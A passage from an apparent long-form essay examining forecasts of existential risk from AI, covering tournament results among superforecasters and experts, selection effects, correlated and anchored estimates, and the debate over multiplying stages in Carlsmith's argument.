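| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The assumption narrows the gap between experts and superforecasters only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement about this century must concern what happens after AGI arrives. When the period is extended by another hundred years, the experts' estimate is only a little over twice the superforecasters'. Many superforecasters apparently thought that AGI could destroy humanity but would probably take longer to do it.

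Their answers are not very consistent. If the risk is 1% given AGI by 2070, and 0.225% overall, then the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be more than 22.5%. Yet the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, which makes its arrival by 2070 more likely than not. The definitions may explain part of this, since the later survey's definition of AGI was demanding. A group's medians also need not be consistent the way one person's beliefs should be. But some people may have given a low estimate of AI risk at first because they had not pictured AGI clearly, and raised it when a question made them do so.

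Another difficulty is that the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" given AGI without saying that AI had to be the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was already 1%. If they took the later question literally, the assumption of AGI may have raised their estimate only slightly. Hadshar treats the answers as estimates of AI risk, and many participants probably understood the question that way, but the ambiguity makes the more than fourfold rise less certain.

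### Where they would put the money

The superforecasters were sceptical about AI extinction but still saw value in funding work on AI risk. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share both times.

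For a third question, participants divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything to prevent catastrophes. AI again came first, except among the superforecasters after the tournament, who gave more to nuclear risk. This is consistent with their forecasts that nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, so another dollar or researcher would do more good there even if nuclear risk deserved more in total.

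At today's population, a 2.13% chance of catastrophe amounts to at least 17 million expected deaths, so a person can think Yudkowsky is wildly wrong about the odds and still want governments to take the danger seriously.

### The experts who predicted others best

Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, and within both groups the people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The difference is most striking among the AI experts. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the group as a whole:

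| Median for AI by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Top fifth (16) | All AI experts (29–30) | Top fifth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave extinction less than a tenth of the probability that AI experts as a whole did, and a lower probability than the median superforecaster did. If reciprocal scores identify good judges of the distant future, this is evidence against the higher estimates, because these experts know the subject.

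The median of five people is just the middle person's answer. The superforecasters' higher scores may also reflect their familiarity with one another rather than good judgement. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters led because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which would make their answers easier for them to guess. An expert who already shared their outlook would have had a similar advantage.

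The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting opinions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall at predicting events, based on 38 of the shorter-range questions.

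## Whether the arguments people meet are a fair sample

The experts in the 2022 tournament were about as accurate as the superforecasters on near-term events, so anyone who discounts their higher estimates of AI risk needs a reason other than poor forecasting. One possible reason is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the arguments or people someone meets are not a fair sample of those that exist. An expert could sensibly weigh everything they had read and still end up too worried if worried people had written most of it.

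Nuño Sempere's January 2023 essay, *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, is the best-known statement of this objection by a founder of Samotsvety. Sempere wrote that high estimates, such as "80% doom by 2070", made him uneasy. He blamed the selective way people discover and pass on arguments, problems in how the community forms its beliefs, and the uncertainty that builds up when a chain of reasoning uses imperfect concepts. This account relies on the summary he posted on the discussion site The Motte and on another reader's description, not on the essay itself.

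The objection in the summary is to high estimates, and someone can reject an estimate of 80% while thinking that a 5% or 10% risk calls for urgent work. In what appears to be his own reply to a reader, Sempere concluded only that nobody yet knows how the danger would unfold. He also helped to found a group that forecasts large catastrophes, which suggests that he did not think them too unlikely to matter.

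### An unequal search for arguments

The objection is that many people work full time on the case for AI catastrophe, funded by donors who share their concern, while very few work full time on the case against it. People who search harder for arguments find more of them, and they pass on the ones they find convincing. Other people then judge the danger by the arguments that reach them. If this is right, they will overestimate the danger even if nobody has lied or reasoned badly.

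Suppose there are ten independent, equally strong arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, five on each side. Each argument for catastrophe doubles the odds, and each argument against halves them. A reader who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If she hears all ten arguments, their effects cancel and she stays at 10%. If she hears four arguments for catastrophe and one against, her odds are multiplied by eight to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

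She handled each argument correctly. Her mistake was to treat the five she had heard as the only ones, and it isn't obvious how she should correct for this. If those five are the only arguments, 47% is right. If she has missed one counterargument and nothing else, she should drop to 31%, and if she has missed two, to 18%. She can't work out how many good counterarguments a better search would have found just from knowing that other people searched unevenly.

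According to one reader, Sempere claimed in an essay that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. The reader thought this claim needed heavy caveats. Academics win praise for exposing the limits of current AI, for example by finding tasks at which larger models do worse. They may not form a community with a shared purpose, but the reader thought that incentives and hours of work mattered more. This objection is fair for arguments about when AGI will arrive, which was the reader's main concern. It is weaker for arguments about whether AGI would be dangerous, because a paper on the failures of today's models gives no reason to think that a much more capable successor would be safe.

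The published criticism looks like the work of people with less time to spend. In *Motivation gaps*, a self-described critic of the case for AI existential risk concedes that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy and very unlikely to convince a believer. One likely reason is that people who think AI may kill everyone have a strong incentive to spend years on the question, while people who find the idea silly would rather work on something else.

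LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, has far more arguments that controlling advanced AI will be hard than that it will be easy. One commenter there called this a selection effect. Another replied that the forum might be selecting for good arguments, which happen to point that way. A true claim would attract more and better arguments than its denial, so both explanations predict the same imbalance, and counting the arguments can't decide between them. It would be more informative to pay capable people to look for counterarguments and see whether they find any good ones.

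A different kind of selection could put AI near the top of a list of dangers even after a fair search. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compared AI with climate change, which researchers can study using models they have reason to trust and evidence from large changes in the past. When people can analyse a danger that well, they can often rule out the worst outcomes and worry less. They can't do this for AI, so their initial worry remains. After years of research, the dangers still at the top of the list may be the ones people understand least. The fact that people are still worried about AI after all this study is therefore weaker evidence that the study supports the worry, though it is no reason to think AI is safe, since the initial worry may be justified.

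### Who stays to hear the rest

The people in a field can also be an unfair sample. Even if everyone has access to the same arguments, those who find the first ones convincing may stay while the rest leave. Opinion among those who know the subject best would then overstate how convincing the case is.

Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's description of a selection effect. People hear a first round of arguments for a surprising claim. How compelling each person finds them depends on the arguments' real strength plus some random error. Those who are unimpressed drop out, while the others raise their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply. After several rounds, most of those still listening believe the claim, even though a random group of people who had to hear every round would mostly reject it.

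The effect is stronger when the case is a long series of steps that each sound plausible. Suppose 1,000 people hear a case with five steps, and at each step a random fifth of the people still listening reject it and leave. About 410 people reach the last step, and about 330 accept it. So 80% of the people who hear the whole case believe it, compared with 33% of the original thousand. The believers can also see that each sceptic rejected a step that 80% of listeners accepted. Trammell observes that this makes the believers' position feel extremely secure.

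Real people may be even noisier than this. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* how members of the public reacted to arguments that AI is risky. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their probability of doom from 26% to 0%. The group often struggled to make sense of the ratings, changes in probability and written comments together. If early reactions are this erratic, the people who stay are not necessarily better judges than those who leave.

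Raemon, a LessWrong user, replied that critics' failures had been informative. Raemon had held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk because a clever arguer might make a false but complicated case sound right. Four years of reading critics' responses changed this, because many critics did not seem to understand the main points. Raemon had since found some critics who addressed most of the real points, though none who made the danger seem small. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from it.

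I think Noosphere89 has the better of this exchange, because poor criticism is also what Trammell's filter would produce.

People who leave at the second step never hear the answers given at the fourth, so their objections will look uninformed to anyone who stayed, whether or not the claim is true. Noosphere89 also quoted a writer called 1a3orn, who argued further that if a movement's opening claims are off-putting, fewer outsiders will read far enough to refute its later ones, even if nobody intends this.

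Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, had already applied similar reasoning to effective altruism as a whole. In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, Zhang (2021) gave the example of cryptocurrency startups, most of which made business sense only if the price of bitcoin rose at least fivefold. Even if everyone's estimate of bitcoin's future was unbiased but noisy, only people with high estimates would found or join such companies. People in the industry would therefore give a much rosier forecast than equally clever people outside it.

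Zhang thought that motivated reasoning, the habit of looking harder for reasons to believe what one wants to be true, made the problem worse. A former consultant had described analysing the costs and benefits of a medical device for the company developing it. He thought he was being objective at the time, but years later he saw that he had slightly favoured the device in almost every choice. The journal's reviewers noticed nothing because each choice was reasonable.

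Zhang expected this where people have ideological reasons to want a particular answer, rarely find out whether they were right, and have little contact with respected outsiders who disagree. Effective altruism did badly on all three counts, though Zhang acknowledged that the list left out points in the movement's favour, such as its habit of open and vigorous debate.

The critique's evidence is weaker than its theory, and little of it concerns AI. Most of the examples are charities and other organisations whose estimates of their own impact fell when checked. Zhang had one main example from work on humanity's long-term future, a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. An outside reviewer's estimates were noticeably lower than the group's, but the reviewer considered the group unusually transparent rather than unusually bad. When a reader objected that the examples were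 a biased selection, Zhang agreed, and concluded only that some motivated reasoning was certainly present and that it might be common.

### The tournament's experts

There is better evidence that selection affected who took part in the 2022 tournament. Of its experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The high figure among experts is not surprising, because the organisers had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". One reader of the results argued that the large share of effective altruists had probably shifted the experts' estimates.

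The figure covers experts in every field, so the share among the AI experts may have been different. It also doesn't show how many people became worried about AI because of friends they made at meetups and how many went to meetups because they were already worried.

The five Samotsvety members with weaker ties to effective altruism put the probability of AI takeover at a little over half the whole group's figure, which gives a very rough idea of how large the effect might be. If attending meetups had doubled an expert's estimate of extinction from AI, halving the estimates of everyone who had attended would leave the AI experts' median between 1.5% and 3%, still about four to eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Ties to effective altruism would have to matter far more than they seem to have in Samotsvety to explain the whole gap.

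Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' forecasts of it. This is another sign that people had heard an uneven sample of opinion. People who mostly talk to others who share their fears would make this mistake, but so would people who assume that others think as they do.

### Researchers who did not answer

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems, because the organisers invite people who have published in the field, whatever movement they belong to. AI Impacts ran one in October 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered. In January 2024 the press reported it as showing a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view.

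Only 15% of the roughly 18,500 researchers invited took part. If worried researchers were more willing to take the survey, the results would overstate the field's concern. One critic said that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about this kind of bias, and suspected that respondents were younger, less well paid and more likely to work at universities.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the survey's results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. He reckoned that if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be about 20%.

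The survey could have found that 40% of respondents were worried even if only 18% of the researchers invited were. If 182 of 1,000 invited researchers were worried, and a third of them replied but only a ninth of the rest did, the organisers would get about 61 answers from worried researchers and 91 from the others. That would match the survey's 15% response rate and 40% worried share. Even if nobody who failed to reply was worried, the worried respondents would still make up 6% of everyone invited, which is 40% of the 15% who replied.

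The organisers compared response rates across groups of researchers and found most were similar. They also said the invitation had not described the topic very specifically, which would have made it harder for worried researchers to select themselves. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the survey favourably with another large one that had a 4% response rate and apparently no reported attempt to measure this bias. These points make a severe bias less likely, but researchers with the same job and background can still differ in how much they worry about AI, and nobody knows what those who did not respond thought.

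A critic proposed inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and paying them about $100 each, which might bring in many of the people who ignore an ordinary invitation. This would help show how many researchers are worried, but it would be less help in judging whether they are right, because the survey's organisers stressed that very few respondents had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI.

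### Selection among the sceptics

Sceptics are not a random sample either. Three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers, and a 2023 follow-up chose its sceptical panellists for their low estimates. The reader who disputed Sempere's claim about unequal effort also thought selection affected funders, because institutions choose competent generalists to give money away, and such people tend to favour economic arguments and underweight detailed arguments about a technology. Zhang saw pressure in the other direction, because nearly every organisation in effective altruism depended so heavily on Open Philanthropy that independent criticism of it seemed unrealistic.

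Some arguments for high risk may also never reach the public. Someone who works out a detailed way for an AI to kill everybody has a good reason to keep it private, so readers may see only vaguer versions. This is hard to check, and people could appeal to secret arguments to support almost any conclusion, but the possibility means that the published arguments could be biased in either direction.

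Sceptics' historical examples have a similar problem. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have pointed out that people once feared technologies such as printing, trains and computers, which turned out well. A critic replied that this sample is biased towards safe technologies, because it consists of those that proved safe enough to become familiar. The examples show that people often fear new technology too much, but not how often such fears are wrong, because nobody compiled the list by counting all the warnings and checking what followed.

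Readers could correct for selection if it ran in only one direction and by a known amount. Zhang considered such a correction for motivated reasoning and argued that the size of the bias varies too much from case to case for a standard one to work. The same difficulty applies to AI risk. A reader who halves every estimate from an AI safety researcher has chosen the factor of two by judgement, and another reader could defend a factor of ten or no correction at all.

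*Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends judging the argument on its merits instead of by who proposes it. Its author doubts that expertise helps much with forecasts more than a decade ahead, and suggests that an eight-year-old's view of a coming apocalypse may deserve as much weight as a physician's. That comparison goes too far, and accepting it would leave no reason to listen to superforecasters. But the recommendation is sound for anyone with time to follow it. How an argument reached a reader can be a reason to look for missing objections, but it can't make the argument's premises false. Someone who suspects that selection has made Carlsmith's case look too strong still has to find the premise that is weaker than it seems.

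## Why many agreeing estimates can count as few

Even if selection didn't bias which AI researchers people hear from, their answers could give a misleading impression of how much they know between them. If they all formed their view of the danger from the same report, a mistake in it would affect every answer, and asking another thousand researchers wouldn't correct it. Estimates that share sources or reasoning are correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent estimates. Sempere's complaint in January 2023 about how the community forms its beliefs probably covered some of this too.

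Many people's estimates can share a single source, such as an event they all attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impeded its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who had known least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. A poll of the audience afterward would have collected many estimates that the same event had shifted. They may still have been right to change their minds, since a sound argument would also have shifted their estimates together.

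### What an extra estimate adds

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all the estimates are equally reliable and every pair of errors has the same correlation, *r*. Then *n* estimates are worth this many independent ones:

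*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the expected error of the average. Suppose each person's squared error is 1 on average. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of 1/*n*. Correlated errors cancel less, so the expected squared error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing 1 by this gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally accurate.

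Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9.

| Correlation | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | 100 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many people answer, their estimates can't count as more than 1/*r* independent estimates, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called it surprising how little another expert usually adds to a group of correlated ones. Ten colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as 1.22 independent estimates, and an eleventh would add less than 0.01. An outsider with equally large but unrelated errors would add 1, provided the average gave the outsider nearly as much weight as the ten colleagues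 together.

Such outsiders are hard to find. According to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly, and the ways to make them more independent are to use different data or methods.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for estimates of AI catastrophe. Measuring it would require comparing people's errors on many similar questions with known answers, and there are no such questions. It can't be inferred from the spread of estimates either, because people disagree only through the parts of their errors that they don't share. In the 2022 tournament, most AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 lay between one in a thousand and near certainty, but they could still contain a large shared error. If one false assumption had multiplied everyone's odds by ten, those odds would differ by the same factors as they would have without it.

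For the same reason, the tournament's confidence intervals can look more reassuring than they should. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' median on extinction from any cause was only twice the lower. Another reader explained that the interval described what the median member of the group would forecast. It accounts for chance differences in which superforecasters took part, but not for mistakes they share.

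### Shared reading

People can make the same mistake without copying each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the agreement between judges using five factors, including how many pieces of evidence the judges use, how they weigh that evidence and how reliable they are. The central factor was how closely the pieces of evidence correlate. For example, one forecaster might watch spending on AI chips and another might watch scores on AI tests. If spending and scores rise together, the forecasters will tend to agree, and if neither measure is a good guide to danger, both forecasters will be wrong. But Broomell and Budescu also found that adding a judge typically helps more than adding a piece of evidence, so asking more people can still help even when their estimates correlate.

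The tournament gave all participants the same background material. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had borrowed the structure of Carlsmith's argument and filled in their own numbers. Those forecasters may have thought hard about each number, but if Carlsmith had left out a route to catastrophe or to safety, they all would have left it out too.

When combining people's estimates, it helps to know exactly what evidence they share. Suppose Carla and Dev both start with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Both read a report that multiplies the odds by four, and each finds separate evidence that doubles them. Both end up at odds of 8 to 9, about 47%. Someone who treated their estimates as independent would count the report twice and arrive at 88%. Counting it once gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, still higher than either person's own estimate. *Combining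 Overlapping Information* analyses problems like this, where experts' opinions depend on shared information. In practice, people often publish their final estimate without listing the evidence behind it, so readers can't tell what to count only once.

### Deference and cascades

A forecaster can also adopt a conclusion without the reasons for it. Forecasters defer when they move their probability towards another person's because of who that person is. A biology expert in the tournament admitted going along with everyone else's forecasts on the AI questions because they had little to contribute. This did not affect the AI experts' median, since the person was not in that group, but it added a forecast to the total without adding any information about AI.

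This may have been sensible for the biologist, who probably ended up with a better forecast, but it causes problems when somebody else counts forecasts. Liam Robins's 2026 estimate relies heavily on the superforecasters' median, so a reader who averages his figure with theirs counts the superforecasters twice. One remedy is for people to publish the probability they would give on their own reading of the arguments, separately from the one they act on. This is harder if their own reading depends on their peers, and the institute's follow-up study found that a participant's view could change if their peers changed their minds.

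In an information cascade, people defer to those who spoke before them, until nearly everyone relies on the same few pieces of evidence. Suppose people decide in turn whether a danger is serious, and in fact it isn't. They start out thinking both answers equally likely. Each studies the matter privately, gets the right answer two times in three, and then announces a verdict without giving reasons.

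Ella happens to get it wrong and announces that the danger is serious. Finn also gets it wrong and agrees with her. Grace gets it right, but she knows of two studies that point the other way and has no reason to think hers is better, so she agrees with them. Hugo realises that Grace would have agreed whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He has the same two studies to weigh against his own, and he agrees too. Everyone after him does the same, so a hundred people may be relying on two studies.

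If people follow their own study whenever the other evidence is tied, a large group settles on the wrong verdict one time in five, even though everyone reasons correctly. If a hundred people instead voted in secret after their private studies, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The AI debate differs from this example because people publish reasons and probabilities as well as verdicts, so later readers can recover much of the evidence. Cascades are also fragile. Everyone after Finn is relying on two studies, so a few good new ones announced in public should change their minds. Karger and colleagues reported that neither side in the tournament moved much, which counts against a simple cascade in either group. It doesn't rule one out, because people may defend a belief long after forgetting how they formed it. One participant suspected that strong team identities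 had also made people stubborn.

### Anchoring on published figures

Anchoring is people's tendency to give an answer close to a number they have just seen, even when that number should carry little weight. A reader of the tournament's results noted that the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates: 5% four times, 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The experts' median estimates for extinction were near 5%, and the reader suspected that the experts had been afraid to stray far from that figure.

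The superforecasters had access to the same list, yet their median was far lower from the start. The reader's explanation was that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors and had noticed that most of the figures came from effective altruists. That may be right, but the list could also have had little effect and the two groups simply disagreed. Another participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought the list had lowered people's estimates because they saw Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate as the most alarmed position and didn't want to look more extreme.

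The evidence of anchoring is stronger among the public. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, it gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for the chance as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". One reader of the results reported a new median of 1 in 15 million, and another reported 1 in 30 million. In either case, changing the question reduced the estimate by a factor of roughly a million.

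An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Using made-up numbers, the critic said that if the new wording had cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, both groups would still have been affected far less than the public. Cuts of that size would lower the median AI estimates to about 0.0004% for superforecasters and 0.0003% for experts, leaving almost no disagreement to explain.

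The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. One reader proposed separating their effects by showing some people percentages with rare examples, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and others odds with common examples, such as a die landing on five. If the format had the larger effect, most published estimates of AI risk would be suspect, because people nearly always give them as percentages. The problem would be easier to avoid if the examples mattered more.

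Asking about a disaster may itself affect everyone's answer. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The tournament asked about humanity's end in many ways. One participant, who was already sceptical of such tournaments and soon dropped out, compared the early questions to a push poll, a survey meant to plant an opinion. If that complaint is right, both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures could be too high.

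### The same discount for superforecasters

Superforecasters have their own shared sources. Many learned their methods, including their preference for the outside view, in the same tournaments. If their shared suspicion that people were overhyping AI again was wrong, many of them made the same mistake.

The superforecasters' greater number therefore adds very little. If errors within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions would count as 1.98 independent estimates and 30 AI experts as 1.94. At a correlation of 0.3, the figures would be 3.2 and 3.1. The superforecasters may still deserve more trust because of their records.

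Some of the agreement within each group may come from general attitudes to danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. One reader suggested giving participants personality tests, expecting the worried ones to be more anxious and more open to unusual ideas. But the experts were no more pessimistic than the superforecasters about asteroids.

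Discounting for correlation makes a group's estimate less certain but does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose twenty people's combined estimate is 10%, and each person's odds are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If their errors were independent, the likely range would be about 6% to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to about 2% to 37%, but the combined estimate would still be 10%.

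The discount can still change what a reader should believe, because weaker evidence should move people less from where they started. Someone who thought the risk was 0.1% before hearing the twenty estimates should stay closer to 0.1% after learning that the estimates were correlated, and someone who started at 50% should stay closer to 50%. Forecasters who use correlation to defend a low estimate are relying on a low starting point, which they must also defend.

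### Whether published estimates ran low

Shared pressures could also have made the published figures too low. A reader of Carlsmith's draft report, who considered catastrophe very likely, thought effective altruists had been understating the danger for years. By this account, someone privately believes the risk is 25% or 70%, worries about looking like a crackpot, and finds reasons to publish a figure between 1% and 10%. The reader's main example was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had given that range in 2017. After writing privately to researchers, the reader had concluded that at least 80% of specialists would put the risk above 10%.

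Another forum member offered to bet against this, and a survey followed in 2021. The 44 respondents, who worked on long-term AI risk, gave a median probability of 30% that AI systems would fail to do what the people deploying them wanted and that this would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. That outcome covers much more than extinction, so the survey doesn't show that 1% to 10% was too low for a narrower catastrophe. One commenter thought both sets of figures were biased, since organisations gain credibility by sounding moderate and people choose to work on AI safety because they are worried.

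A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling the pressure while answering a similar survey. The commenter felt odd giving 65% to outcomes that reputable effective altruists would probably put at only 10%, but did so anyway, believing the answers were anonymous.

Carlsmith replied that he had tried to avoid both understating the risk to seem reasonable and overstating it to be cautious, though he admitted that such biases are hard to remove. His central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The public estimates that came to mind most readily were Ord's 10% and the 5% produced by each of two surveys, and Carlsmith also reached 5%. When an estimate varies that much, a careful person could settle on 5% because it is familiar, or lower it from 9% to 5% because that sounds more respectable, without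 noticing either influence. Asking the same people for signed and anonymous estimates would help show how much the wish to sound respectable affects their answers.

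## Whether long chains of argument deserve distrust

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six probabilities, one for each premise of his argument, and some forecasters distrust such arguments because they are long. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried domain experts and a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help forecast the future. Sempere had made a similar complaint that January. Some of the most worried researchers, by contrast, think that splitting the danger into steps has made it look smaller than it is.

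### A rule of probability and a judgement about reasoning

People who distrust long arguments often confuse a mathematical rule with a claim about how well people reason. The rule is that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen, so a conclusion that needs six steps can't be more likely than the least likely step. People often break this rule because a detailed story can seem more believable than a vague one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

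The rule leaves open how much less likely the conclusion is. For three steps, the calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each later step gets the probability it would have if the earlier ones had happened, which can be close to 1. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses it ten times. The chance of ten heads is a half, not 1 in 1,024, because after one head the other nine are certain.

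The claim about reasoning is that informal arguments with many steps and vague concepts have a poor record, so people should give a new one little weight. This is a reason to doubt the argument, but its conclusion may still be true for some other reason, so a reader who finds that a step fails should go back to what they believed before. Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and catastrophe is certain if it is. If they would otherwise have put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, they should now put it at about 11%. If they would otherwise have said 30%, they should now say 37%.

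The meaning of a vague concept can shift between the steps of an argument, and multiplying the steps' probabilities hides the shift. An argument about AI might use "goal" in an early step to mean whatever a system's training rewards, and in a later step to mean an aim the system would deceive people to protect. A reader can find each step 90% likely under its own meaning of "goal" and still have no reason to accept the conclusion.

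Nobody seems to have measured how poor the record of such arguments is. One of the institute's questions for future research is whether people who trust theoretical arguments more are better or worse forecasters. Elaborate predictions that failed are easy to remember, but a fair test must also count the elaborate ones that came true and the simple ones that failed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

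In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of getting through all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and betting markets put his chance of winning the nomination at about 75%, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%.

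Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome and multiplies their probabilities until the outcome looks very unlikely. He thought people who did this overlooked other routes to the outcome and didn't properly imagine a world in which the earlier stages had already happened. He also thought they avoided probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so each extra stage lowered their estimate. The Alignment Forum's entry on the fallacy more cautiously calls it "purported".

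The weak point in Silver's 2% forecast was the pair of 50% figures at the end. A candidate who had survived months of scrutiny and won early votes was evidently stronger than Silver had believed in August, so Silver should have given him better odds in the remaining stages. Trump's nomination doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

Reluctance to give high probabilities can distort an estimate just as much. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six steps, and the true probability of each is 90% once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9^6, or about 53%. A forecaster who lowers every step to 70% to avoid sounding overconfident gets 12%. Each 70% looks reasonable on its own, but together they cut the estimate by more than three quarters.

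A forecaster can also get 12% by ignoring the connections between steps. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careless or careful about AI, and each step has a 95% chance in a careless world and a 45% chance in a careful one. Each step is then 70% likely on average, and multiplying 70% by itself for six steps gives 12% again. But the true probability of all six is 37%, nearly all of it from the careless world. Someone who had seen five steps happen should give the sixth about 94%, because those five would be strong evidence that the world was careless.

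*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) treats these hidden connections between premises as the main problem. For example, someone who thinks commercial incentives usually defeat caution will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them. Someone who doubts this may give both steps a low probability, forgetting that if companies did build such systems, the doubt would look mistaken. The paper treats other routes to the outcome as a smaller problem, since most stories of AI takeover involve most of Carlsmith's premises.

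Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He had considered other routes to success and found them very unlikely, and he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have happened. But businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass each stage, and Kaufman thought this worked much better than guessing the total. One of Yudkowsky's readers also reported that someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project recalled its top forecasters using the method all the time.

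Kaufman wanted to see more successes and failures before anyone called the method a fallacy. That was fair, because two cases chosen by a critic can't show how often the method fails. But his own example is also limited, because a business can count how many people pass each stage and correct its figures, while nobody has such counts for AI takeover.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was largely a product of its format. If people give each step about 50% in order to seem reasonable, multiplying six steps gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate lay between the two. Carlsmith answered that some claims do need splitting up, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the case for AI catastrophe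 had at least three separate parts: that AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to do it.

Soares also tried the format on himself, and his probabilities came to 77% for a three-step version of the argument and about 69% for the six-step version. Doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by only about eight points, though he was on guard against the effect. Most of the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5% must therefore come from disagreement about the steps.

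### Which outcome needs everything to go right

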